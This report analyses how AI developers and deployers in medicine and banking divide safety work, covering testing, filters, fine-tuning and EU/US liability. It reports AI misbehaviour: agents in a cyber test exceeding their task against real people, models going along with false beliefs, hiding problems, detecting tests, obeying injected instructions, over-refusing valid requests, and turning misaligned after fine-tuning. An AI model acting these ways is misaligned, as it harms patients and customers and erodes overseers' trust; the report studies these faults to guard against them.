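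Developers already run some domain tests with each release. OpenAI's October system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), includes HealthBench and a newer MentalHealthBench. Running these tests in-house is fast and can reveal a fault before launch, but OpenAI writes the tests, trains the models and reports the scores. Artificial Analysis also runs HealthBench, which removes the conflict of interest in reporting, but OpenAI's view of a good medical answer may still have shaped both the test and its models.

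Government testers concentrate on dangers shared across industries. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence over people as major areas of its testing. Tests in these areas matter to hospitals and banks, but they don't replace tests of prescriptions or credit decisions.

Public testing can also stop while companies continue to release models. In August 2026, AI agents in one of the AI Security Institute's cyber tests went beyond their task and took action against real people. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and improved its controls. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute was ready to resume most testing by 1 October. In the meantime, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and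 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

Harvey's legal test suggests another way to divide the work. Harvey sells AI tools to lawyers, so it knows what their tasks look like. It contributed a set of tasks, which it keeps private so that developers can't train on them, and Artificial Analysis runs the test on each company's models. Hospital suppliers could do the same through a purchasing group, which would spread the cost as a shared evaluation does. They would still have to agree on what counts as a serious error, and a supplier with a competitive advantage in testing might prefer to keep its cases private.

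Each supplier would also need some cases of its own. If a test of n independent cases finds no serious error, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A clean result on 300 notes rules out a rate above about 1% at that confidence level, but ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 notes. At three minutes a note, a doctor would need 150 hours to review them for each version the supplier adopts. A shared medical test can save some of those hours, but only to the extent that its cases resemble the notes the supplier's doctors will sign.

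## What deployers can add and what they can undo

A hospital supplier that finds a fault in its model usually can't repair it at the source, because the developer controls the weights and the post-training. The supplier can put safeguards around the model or, if the developer allows, fine-tune it. Some of these measures work very well against particular faults, but others can leave the product less safe than the model the supplier bought.

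### Instructions

A deployer can change its system prompt in an afternoon, so instructions are the quickest safeguard to try. They work best when the model can already produce the right answer but doesn't do so by default.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested a fault of this kind in *When helpfulness backfires*, published in npj Digital Medicine. They gave five models requests for medical information that rested on a simple mistake, such as asking why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is a brand name for acetaminophen. The models could match brand and generic names almost perfectly, yet three of them went along with all 50 requests. The researchers then added two hints to the prompt, one that the model could refuse and one that it should first recall the facts about the drugs.

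| Model | Refused without hints | Refused with both hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| GPT-4o | 0 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| Llama 3 70B | 21 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 of 50 | 31 of 50 |

GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused a little over 60% of the requests when they were given permission to refuse and no other hint. The second hint is harder to use in a real product because the deployer has to know in advance which fact a user will get wrong. A hospital supplier could list the names of common drugs, but not every false belief a patient might have. The fifth and smallest model, Llama 3 8B, mostly refused without giving the right reason, so a patient would not have learned that the two names mean the same drug.

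All five models are old, but the *Pander Score* results from August 2026 showed that newer models also follow a user's false belief, especially when they have a task to finish.

Instructions are less dependable for agents. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026), a safety instruction raised the share of cases that Llama 3.3 70B handled safely at the start of a session from 23.6% to 60.6%. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B improved only from 5.7% to 14.8%. With the same instruction, the smaller model reached 87.4% after working through some ordinary tasks in the session. A bank's agent serves a new customer every few minutes, so it may spend much of its time in the riskier early state. Tests that use only long sessions would miss these early failures.

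A deployer's instructions can also make a model less safe. *The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents* (2026) compared three system prompts for a well-being app. A moderately supportive prompt did not measurably reduce safety, but a strongly validating one lowered the average score for ethical safety from 1.44 to 1.06. When a user who was drinking alone asked how to hide the bottles from family, several models gave step-by-step advice. Grok, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen became much less safe under the strongly validating prompt, while Claude and MiniMax changed little. How much a careless prompt reduces safety therefore depends partly on the developer's post-training.

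Many system prompts mix good and bad instructions. *AISPA* (2026) examined the system prompts of 88 products and found that 87 contained at least one instruction that protects users and 34 contained at least one problematic instruction. The average prompt grew from about 9,000 characters in 2024 to more than 30,000 in 2025. At roughly four characters per token, a 30,000-character prompt adds about 7,500 tokens to each request, which the deployer pays for. Each added rule may also interact with the older ones, so the deployer has to repeat its tests.

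### Retrieval from approved sources

With retrieval, the product's software searches documents that the deployer has approved and gives the relevant passages to the model, with instructions to answer from them. This helps when the model lacks a fact or has learned an outdated one. For example, a hospital can supply a list of the drugs it stocks, which a general-purpose model would not otherwise have.

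Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025) measured how much the choice of source matters in *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots for Cancer Information*. Ordinary chatbots made something up in about 40% of their answers to questions about cancer. GPT-4 made nothing up when it had to rely on material from Japan's national cancer information service, and made something up in 6% of answers when it used Google search results. But the chatbots that relied on the cancer service's material left more questions unanswered, because that material didn't cover everything patients asked.

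A model can still misread a correct document, and somebody has to keep the documents up to date. But a hospital already employs pharmacists who maintain its drug list, and it has no staff who could retrain a model.

### Filters and the errors they miss

A filter is a separate program, often a small AI model, that checks the user's request or the model's answer. Its value depends on c, the share of the model's actual errors that it catches. If a share p of the model's answers contain a serious error, the share that remains after filtering is:

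remaining errors = p(1 − c)

Suppose a product handles 100,000 queries and the model makes a serious error on 2% of them (p = 2%), which is 2,000 errors. Suppose the filter also wrongly flags 5% of the 98,000 good answers.

| | Filter catches 90% | Filter catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors stopped | 1,800 | 1,000 |
| Errors left | 200 | 1,000 |
| Good answers stopped | 4,900 | 4,900 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 73% | 83% |

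The same filter can add safety or undo it. Its seller may report that it catches 90% of a standard set of bad answers, but those answers may look nothing like the errors of the model it is supposed to check. A filter trained on the same textbooks as the model will tend to accept the same wrong dose. Shared blind spots also limit what a second filter can add. Out of 2,000 errors, two filters that each catch 90% would miss only 20 if they were independent, but 200 if their blind spots were identical.

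A deployer can find out which column applies to it by having people read some of the answers that the filter let through. In a random sample of 1,000, they should find about 2 errors if the filter catches 90%, and about 11 if it catches half. At three minutes an answer, that takes 50 hours. Checking all 6,700 alarms that the 90% filter raises would take 335 hours at the same speed, and nearly three quarters of that time would be spent on answers that were fine.

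A filter for a narrow danger can work very well. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic trained to stop Claude from helping with especially dangerous weapons. The filters cut the share of trick requests that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, which corresponds to a c of about 95%. They also raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and used about 24% more computing power. Few deployers could afford to develop similar filters for prescriptions.

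General-purpose filters do worse in medicine. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models and four filters on 1,100 dangerous medical requests they had written. The filters prevented some unsafe answers, but they blocked requests bluntly and gave little safe help. Someone who asks about an overdose may urgently need the number of a poison centre, which an empty refusal doesn't provide.

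### Restricted actions and Utah's acne pilot

A deployer can limit which actions the surrounding software will carry out, whatever the model requests. For example, a bank can let its agent block a card but not transfer money. An attacker may still trick the model into requesting a transfer, but the software won't make one. This protection doesn't rely on any AI model's judgment, so it doesn't share the blind spots of the model it restricts.

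*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested rules that specify which tools an agent may use and with what inputs. In a standard test of prompt injection, the rules cut the attack success rate from 41.2% to 2.2%. A deployer has to write such rules for each product, and rules that are too strict will block legitimate work.

Banks and hospitals can't rely on a model's refusals to replace these limits. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) gave 270 harmful instructions to 72 models that controlled a simulated care robot. On average, the models violated the ethical rules in 54.4% of cases. The paper cites earlier evidence that models refuse less reliably when they must produce commands in a fixed format than when they write ordinary text. Agents that look up accounts or order medicines routinely produce such commands.

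Utah's acne pilot restricts an AI system even more tightly. Nolla Health sells an app that photographs an adult's face, asks about medical history and can issue a first prescription for acne. The system can select only from treatment pathways that people approved beforehand, according to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026). It offers creams and other topical treatments but no pills. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that patients with severe or complex acne go to a doctor.

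The company loosens physician review in three stages. The table follows ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

| Stage | Patients | What physicians review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician checks every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
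| 3 | Later patients | A 10% sample each month, and every escalation or side effect | Not stated |

ASCO AI in Oncology describes more frequent checks, daily in the second stage and weekly in the third. To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The company says clinicians already agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations.

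These targets suit a low-risk treatment. By the 3/n rule, 100 patients without a serious event rule out a true rate above about 3%, and 500 rule out a rate above about 0.6%. Those limits would be far too loose for a heart drug. The sampling in the third stage is also thin. If the app issued 1,000 prescriptions in a month and 10 were unsuitable, a 10% sample would contain one of them on average and would have about a 35% chance of containing none. Reviews at that stage happen after patients have received the prescriptions, and mostly estimate how often the system is wrong.

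The short list of treatments does more to protect patients at that stage. Even a wrong choice is an acne cream, which may irritate the skin or be unsuitable during pregnancy but is unlikely to kill anyone. The short list also means the app can't help the patients who need a dermatologist most.

The state has also made Nolla bear some of the risk. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which lasts twelve months, bars the company from using its terms of service to exclude liability for physical harm. The agreement waives only state rules. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the app may count as a medical device, which would raise the question of federal review.

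### Human review

People can catch errors that nobody thought to write a rule for. In another Utah pilot, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. During the first phase, a physician approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, and reviewers analyse every disagreement, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026). The company must show consistent safety before physicians can switch to reviewing renewals after the system has issued them.

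Early results suggest that physician review is worth having. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. At those rates, the AI would recommend renewal for 720 of 1,000 requests, and physicians would dispute about 65 of those recommendations. Under the acne pilot's rules, a system with 91% agreement could not advance. But the sample was small, the physicians were Doctronic's own, and a disagreement doesn't prove that the AI was wrong. The state's AI office has started an independent review.

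Reviewers can also defer to the machine, which is called automation bias. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave some doctors AI advice that contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored about 73% on diagnostic cases, compared with 85% for doctors whose AI advice had no deliberate errors. In Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), a survey of 230 US banking professionals, 34% chose automation bias as the greatest human risk to AI safety, making it the most common answer.

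A doctor who signs forty AI-drafted notes a day without finding a mistake will probably start reading them less carefully. A safer model may therefore get weaker review, which cancels some of the improvement. Deployers can measure this by adding a few notes with known errors to a training exercise and counting how many the doctors catch.

Review also takes more labor than any other safeguard. Reading 100,000 answers at one minute each takes 1,667 hours, close to a year's work for one person. Reading only the answers that trigger a filter takes much less time, but reviewers then miss the errors that the filter passes.

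### Stop controls

A stop control, or kill switch, lets a deployer turn a model off or send its work to people. It can't prevent the first error, but it can prevent repeats. If a new version introduces a fault into 2% of 100,000 daily answers, the product gives about 83 bad answers an hour, or 2,000 a day. Someone has to notice the fault before using the switch, so the switch is of limited use without monitoring.

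Surveys show how ready organisations are to stop an AI system, but not how much harm this prevents. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, published survey results in *AI Pulse Poll reveals rampant uncertainty on enterprise landscape* (2026). 56% of respondents didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, and 32% thought they could do so within an hour. Only 12% said their organisation had a documented shutdown process and tested it regularly.

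Wolters Kluwer asked respondents at banks which part of responding to an AI incident their institution was least prepared for. Kill switches got 34% of the answers and reporting failures to regulators got 38%, which the survey combines into a headline of more than seven in ten. Neither the 34% nor the combined figure measures how many banks lack a kill switch, because respondents were naming their weakest area and could have had a working switch anyway.

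Hospitals seem to be taking the problem more seriously. Bruce (2026), in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*, reports that health IT leaders now design an AI tool's kill switch before launch. The main burden is maintaining a fallback. Doctors must still be able to write notes without the tool, and a bank needs enough staff to answer the calls its AI agent would have handled. This fallback also helps when the developer cuts off access, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 for 19 days.

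### When fine-tuning makes a model safer

Fine-tuning can repair a fault more thoroughly than instructions can. Chen and colleagues trained two of their models on 300 illogical drug requests paired with clear refusals. They then tested the models on 100 similar requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training data.

| Model | Refused before | Refused after | Valid requests answered after |
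|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 12 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 15 of 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 30 of 100 | 99 of 100 | 12 of 20 |

The repair carried over to similar mistakes about singers, writers and places, and the models' scores on ten general benchmarks hardly changed. Unlike the hints, the repair didn't require anyone to foresee the particular mistake.

The last column is less encouraging, because the models refused 5 or 8 of 20 valid requests. That is a false-alarm rate of 25% or 40%, well above the 5% in the filter example. Chen and colleagues see a successful balance, because the models explained each refusal of a valid request and answered most of the others. The test was too small to give a precise rate, but a pharmacist would soon stop using a tool that refused one good question in four.

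### When fine-tuning removes safety

Training a model to be more useful can unintentionally weaken its refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave the first well-known demonstration in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on an ordinary, benign set of instructions and answers, the share of harmful requests it complied with rose from about 5% to roughly 30%. Thousands of new examples in which the model always complied probably weakened the habit of refusing that it had learned in post-training. Adding safety examples to the training data reduced this effect but didn't remove it.

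Narrow training can also change a model's general behaviour. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without mentioning them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. This didn't happen when the training examples made clear that the user wanted flawed code for a class, so the flaws themselves were probably not the cause. The model seems to have learned something closer to "act against the user".

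Fine-tuning on bad medical advice has the same effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small open models on harmful answers to health questions, and up to 40% of the models' answers on other subjects were misaligned. A hospital supplier wouldn't choose such data on purpose, and a clinical data set with a few mistakes is much less extreme. But the result gives suppliers a reason to have clinicians check training examples and to test the finished model on subjects far from medicine.

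Measurements of medical models from 2026 show how much the outcome can vary. The next table gives Li and colleagues' results for five models in the Llama 3.1 8B family.

| Version | Unsafe answers to 1,100 dangerous medical requests |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's general version | 1.6% |
| FuseChat, a further general fine-tune | 4.5% |
| Instruct-Medical-Finetuned | 4.8% |
| Aloe Beta | 23.9% |
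| UltraMedical | 61.2% |

All four later versions did worse than Meta's, but the best medical one gave unsafe answers less than a tenth as often as the worst, so the choice of data and training method matters a great deal. UltraMedical also gave harmful guidance specific enough to act on in 47.5% of cases, compared with 1.5% for Meta's version.

Even a filter that caught 90% of UltraMedical's unsafe answers would not make up for a loss this large. About 6.1% of its answers would still be unsafe, a higher rate than Meta's version has without a filter.

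Two other comparisons also found medical models less safe than the general models they were made from. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical ethics in Japanese conversations, the general model Qwen3-8B had a safety score of 5.60 and a medical model made from it had 4.50. The drop was greater for the larger, 32-billion-parameter versions. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) found that another medical version of Qwen3-8B was worse than the original on every safety measure. For example, it gave biased judgments in 13 of 40 pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's demographic details, compared with 6 of 40 for the original, though with so few pairs, chance could explain that difference.

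The results for care robots partly conflict with this. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* found no significant overall change in safety from medical fine-tuning, and UltraMedical was safer in its tests. The results may differ because one test uses requests for dangerous information and the other uses orders to a machine. A single safety test can therefore miss a loss of safety that another detects. Most of these medical models are small and open, so the results may not apply to a large closed model that a developer fine-tunes on its own servers with its own checks.

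Deployers can limit the damage in several ways. The simplest is to leave the model's weights unchanged and supply medical facts through retrieval. A deployer that needs fine-tuning can mix in examples of correct refusals, as Qi and colleagues did, and train several versions to find one that stays safe. If a model has already become misaligned, more training may reverse the misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore the models tested at OpenAI.

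Deployers that take all these steps still need to repeat the general safety tests after fine-tuning, because the developer's system card describes the model before the deployer changed it. Repeating the tests is fairly quick, since an AI judge can grade 1,100 answers in hours. The 61.2% figure shows how much a deployer could miss by relying on the card.

### What medicine and carmaking ask of bought-in software

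Makers of medical devices and cars have long used software they didn't write and can't fully inspect. Their standards divide the safety work differently.

IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, calls such a component SOUP, short for "software of unknown provenance". The term includes off-the-shelf software not developed for medical use, which fits a general-purpose model. If a failure could injure someone, the device maker must specify what the component has to do, record its exact version and study any list of known faults the supplier publishes. The device maker must also work out what would happen if the component failed. The standard places no requirements on the supplier, so it works only if the device maker can contain the failure from outside the component.

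ISO 26262, which covers electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, involves the supplier more. A supplier can develop a component before knowing which car will use it, but must write down the conditions it assumed. The carmaker then checks whether those conditions hold in its vehicle, and if they don't, somebody has to change the component or the car. When a carmaker and a supplier share the development, they sign an agreement that lists who does which safety task and what evidence each gives the other.

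A hospital supplier that follows the medical approach would use a fixed snapshot of the model, treat the system card as the nearest thing to a list of faults, and build safeguards against faults the card doesn't cover. The card is a poor substitute for such a list because it mostly reports how often the model misbehaves in the developer's tests and rarely identifies specific errors that a buyer could guard against.

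Under the car approach, the developer would also state what it had assumed. It might say that it tested the model for drafting notes that a doctor reads before signing, with a complete patient record and no power to place orders. A supplier that wanted to let the model order drugs would know at once that the developer's evidence didn't cover that use. Developers have little commercial reason to state these assumptions so precisely, since some customers would learn from each one that the model may not suit them.

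Both standards were developed for software that does the same thing each time it gets the same input. A language model may not, so passing a test once is weaker evidence. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, is meant to address part of this problem, but hospital suppliers are not required to follow it.

### Which faults a deployer can contain

A deployer can contain a fault if it can recognise the bad output or keep that output from doing much harm. For most faults, the developer also has work to do.

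| Fault | What the deployer can do | What only the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't know a hospital's drug list | Supply the list through retrieval | Little |
| It accepts a user's false belief | Warn it about the mistakes the deployer can foresee | Train it to object to the others |
| It invents a test result | Compare the note with the patient's record | Make it invent less often |
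| It obeys instructions hidden in an email | Restrict its actions | Make it harder to trick |
| It hides a problem in its own work | Check the software's logs | Make its reports honest |
| A new version refuses less reliably | Add filters, or keep the old snapshot for a while | Restore the refusals |

The hardest faults for a deployer to catch are those that produce a normal-looking answer. If a model leaves a patient's allergy out of a note, a program can find the omission by comparing the note with the patient's record, but only if the record lists the allergy. If the patient mentioned it only in conversation, the program has nothing to compare, and a doctor who wasn't paying attention will sign the note. The deployer's tests may also miss such faults if the model detects that it is being tested.

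For closed models, deployers also can't repair damage from the developer's later training. Li and colleagues found unsafe answers in 0.2% of cases with GPT-5.3 and 4.1% with the newer GPT-5.5. A deployer that upgraded would need a filter that caught about 95% of the new version's unsafe answers to return to the old level, and the filter would also wrongly flag some safe answers.

Fixing the model itself avoids that drawback. In the filter example, a deployer whose filter catches half of the errors could cut the remaining 1,000 to 500 by raising the share it catches to 75%, but this would probably cause more false alarms. The developer could do the same by lowering the model's error rate from 2% to 1%. That would also halve the errors for every other deployer, including those with no filter, though the developer may have little reason to do it if it expects deployers to catch the errors.

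## Who is legally answerable for which part

The law can give a developer a reason to prevent errors that deployers would otherwise have to catch, either by requiring precautions or by making the developer pay for harm. But in the EU and the United States, the companies and people closest to the patient bear most of the responsibility for a particular piece of medical advice.

Suppose a hospital supplier builds a tool on a closed general-purpose model and sells it under its own brand. A doctor asks the tool about methotrexate for arthritis, and it recommends a daily dose. Arthritis patients take methotrexate once a week, and taking it every day can be fatal. The doctor is tired and prescribes the daily dose, which badly injures the patient. The model may have invented the dose, the supplier's software may have retrieved the wrong document, or the supplier's fine-tuning may have damaged the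 model.

### What the EU requires of the developer

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for the products built on them. Under the Act, the developer and the hospital supplier are both "providers", and an organisation that uses the finished product, such as the hospital, is a "deployer".

The developer's duties began on 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must document the model for regulators, tell companies that build on it what it can and cannot do, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. More duties apply if a model poses a "systemic risk", which the EU AI Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model for such risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

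These duties amount to a minimum standard for general safety, but they don't limit how often a model may get a dose wrong. One injured patient would not be a systemic risk, though a fault that produced the same wrong dose in thousands of hospitals might be.

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million since 2 August 2026. For Anthropic, 3% of a year's revenue at its third-quarter pace would be about $2 billion. The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

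So far, the Commission has focused on AI agents that got out of control. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes its spokesman as saying in September that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. A recall would protect people from a dangerous model, but it could also stop every European product that relies on it, including tools that hospitals had spent months validating.

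### What the EU requires of the hospital supplier

In the EU, software that advises doctors on treatment usually counts as a medical device. If device law also requires an outside body to assess it, the AI Act treats it as high-risk. The supplier must then manage the software's risks, keep records, make it suitably accurate and design it so that people can oversee it. The hospital must follow the supplier's instructions and assign competent staff to supervise the software. The Act therefore gives the supplier most of the responsibility for preventing the methotrexate error.

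But these duties haven't started. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July.

| High-risk use | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as judging a person's creditworthiness | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Until then the supplier must still follow ordinary medical device law. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) confirms that the July amendments kept medical devices under the full high-risk rules. That could still change, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to revise the AI Act's list of product laws as part of a reform of device law.

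A supplier can delay the new duties further by putting its tool on the market before 2 August 2028, because the high-risk rules then apply only once the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

This exemption could make the developer's model retirement dates legally important. If the supplier launches in July 2028 on a model with a one-year guarantee, it may need a new model by mid-2029. The regulation doesn't specify whether replacing the model is a significant design change. If it is, the developer's retirement date determines when the supplier's duties begin. Otherwise, the tool could go through several models without ever having to meet the new requirements.

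A supplier's legal duties also depend on how it describes its product. Mayer Brown explains that under draft guidance from May 2026, a company that presents its AI system as broadly useful, without excluding high-risk uses, takes on the high-risk duties. This gives companies a reason to write "not for medical use" in their terms. Doctors may still use the system for medicine, and the wording doesn't make its answers safer.

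### What the developer must tell the supplier

A developer must already give the supplier information about the model's intended tasks, technical requirements and training data. This information helps the supplier connect the model to its product, but is unlikely to show how often the model confuses weekly and daily doses. Developers of open-weight models with free licences don't have to provide even this much unless the model poses a systemic risk.

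*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes a special channel through which a supplier can complain to the AI Office if it doesn't get the required information. But few small suppliers will be keen to report a company whose model they can't easily replace.

When the high-risk duties begin, the supplier and the developer will also need a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the supplier needs to comply. The July amendments added fines for companies that fail to meet this requirement, which covers general-purpose models even if they are free and open-source. The agreement resembles the carmakers' agreements with their suppliers.

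When a company turns an ordinary AI system, such as a chat app, into a high-risk one, the original maker must provide documentation, describe known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. The maker is exempt if it has clearly stated that customers must not make this change. A hospital that ignored such a statement would take on the legal duties for the high-risk system without a right to the maker's help.

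### When a modifier becomes a developer in law

A supplier that fine-tunes a model may become the developer of the modified model in law. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set an indicative threshold. The modifier takes on a developer's duties if its extra training uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model:

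C_modification > C_original / 3

If the supplier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is instead fixed at a third of 10²⁵ calculations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other models.

Almost no hospital supplier will reach these thresholds. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens. Computation grows roughly in line with the amount of text, so a supplier would have to train that model on about 5 trillion tokens to reach them. That is 50,000 times the 100 million tokens in a set of 100,000 clinical notes with 1,000 tokens each.

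The European Commission (2025) expects few modifications to qualify now and designed the rule mainly for the future. It reasons that such heavy training will probably change a model's abilities or risks significantly. That is plausible, but much lighter training can also remove a model's safety, as it did in the medical model UltraMedical.

The threshold makes more sense for deciding who documents a model than for judging whether the model is safe. A supplier below the threshold is still responsible for its finished product, but a company that only fine-tunes a medical model and passes it on to suppliers may have few obligations beyond the written agreement.

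A modifier above the threshold has to document only its own changes and new training data, unless the original model poses a systemic risk. In that case, the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on the duties that apply to models with systemic risk.

If a supplier fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's interface, the developer still controls the weights, which may affect who counts as the modifier. If a developer has clearly excluded its model from the EU market, a supplier that puts the model into a European product legally becomes the model's developer, even if it does no fine-tuning.

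### Whether to regulate those who modify models

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares three ways to deal with harmful modifications. It defines modification broadly enough to include software added around a model.

| Option | What it could achieve | What it could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate the modifiers | Regulators can act directly against a harmful change | Thousands of varied firms to supervise, and costs that small firms may not be able to bear |
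| Make developers reduce the risk from modifications | Safeguards become harder to remove, and regulators supervise fewer companies | Developers may ban useful changes or watch customers closely |
| Clarify negligence law or publish voluntary guidance | No new system of regulation | Firms may ignore guidance, and victims may struggle to prove what went wrong |

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance for both developers and those who modify their models. If a government regulates developers, it should also require them to consider how others might modify their models and to add safeguards where feasible. Regulators should monitor the harm that modified models cause, and regulate the modifiers only if these measures are not enough.

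The recommendation has drawbacks for hospitals. A developer that must answer for its customers' changes may simply forbid fine-tuning. That would prevent another UltraMedical, but it would also prevent repairs such as training models on 300 examples to reject illogical drug requests. Close monitoring could mean storing conversations for longer, which is a particular problem when they contain patients' records. Many of these measures wouldn't work at all for open-weight models. A developer might also avoid limits on its own training by having a subsidiary do the prohibited part.

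If direct regulation became necessary, Williams and colleagues suggest limiting it to those who modify already regulated models. It would apply to modifiers who knowingly weakened the safeguards significantly or had other reasons to think they had created an unacceptable risk. They would have to register, then show either that the risk hadn't reached an unacceptable level or that they had dealt with it.

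This test handles deliberate removal of safeguards better than the EU's computation threshold does. But a hospital supplier is more likely to weaken refusals by accident, and accidental weakening might not meet either condition. A warning from the developer could close part of this gap, because Williams and colleagues treat such a warning as a reason to suspect a problem. Requiring suppliers to repeat the developer's general safety tests after fine-tuning would close more of it, at a modest cost.

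The case for any of these rules still rests mainly on experiments. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified examples of modified models causing harm, though they note that it is hard to prove a modification caused the harm.

### Who compensates a patient in the EU

The AI Act mainly tries to prevent harm. Compensation for the methotrexate patient would come under national malpractice law or product liability law. The EU has had rules on defective products since 1985 and updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. Member states must put the new directive, 2024/2853, into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that go on the market after that date.

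A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will have to pay for injuries caused by a defect even if it wasn't careless, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains. The same applies to the hospital supplier, because the directive treats software as a product. A model inside the tool can count as a component, and the maker of a defective component is also liable if that component made the whole product defective.

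| Cause of the wrong dose | Supplier | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| The model invented it | Liable if the tool is defective | Liable if the model itself is defective |
| The supplier's software retrieved the wrong document | Liable if the tool is defective | Probably not liable |
| The supplier's fine-tuning damaged the model | Liable if the tool is defective | Probably not liable |

When both companies are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from either, and the two then divide the cost. The doctor's mistake doesn't reduce what a liable company owes the patient.

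The first row will probably cause the most argument. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The developer could say that nobody is entitled to expect correct doses from a general-purpose model, especially if the model's documentation warns that it can invent facts. The supplier could reply that the developer advertised the model's medical skill. No court has yet applied the new directive to this question.

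The patient would also struggle to prove what went wrong inside the model. Courts will be able to order companies to disclose evidence, and to presume a defect if a company refuses. They will also be able to presume a defect or its link to the injury when the claim is likely to be true but too technical for the patient to prove.

Patients generally have ten years after a product goes on the market to bring a claim, much longer than most models stay available. By the time of a trial, the developer may have retired the version that gave the wrong dose. The supplier could then rerun the question only if the developer had kept the weights and agreed to help, so the supplier should keep its own detailed records.

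The directive covers injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not purely financial loss, so a bank customer whose AI agent sends a payment to the wrong account can't claim under it. ActuIA gives the example of JPMorgan, which makes customers bear the losses an AI agent causes.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove claims based on carelessness, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left and the difficulty of dividing responsibility among several companies. Members of the European Parliament disagree about whether to bring such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

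### Sector rules and contracts in the United States

Congress has not passed an equivalent of the AI Act, so a US patient would rely mostly on state law and rules for particular industries. The patient would probably sue the doctor and the hospital for malpractice first. Following a tool's advice is not an automatic defence, because a court would ask whether a careful doctor would have checked the dose.

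If the tool counts as a medical device, the FDA holds the supplier responsible as its manufacturer. Federal law exempts some software from device rules if it lets a doctor review the reasons for its recommendations. A developer that handles patient data for the supplier has duties under HIPAA, the health privacy law, but these don't cover the accuracy of medical advice.

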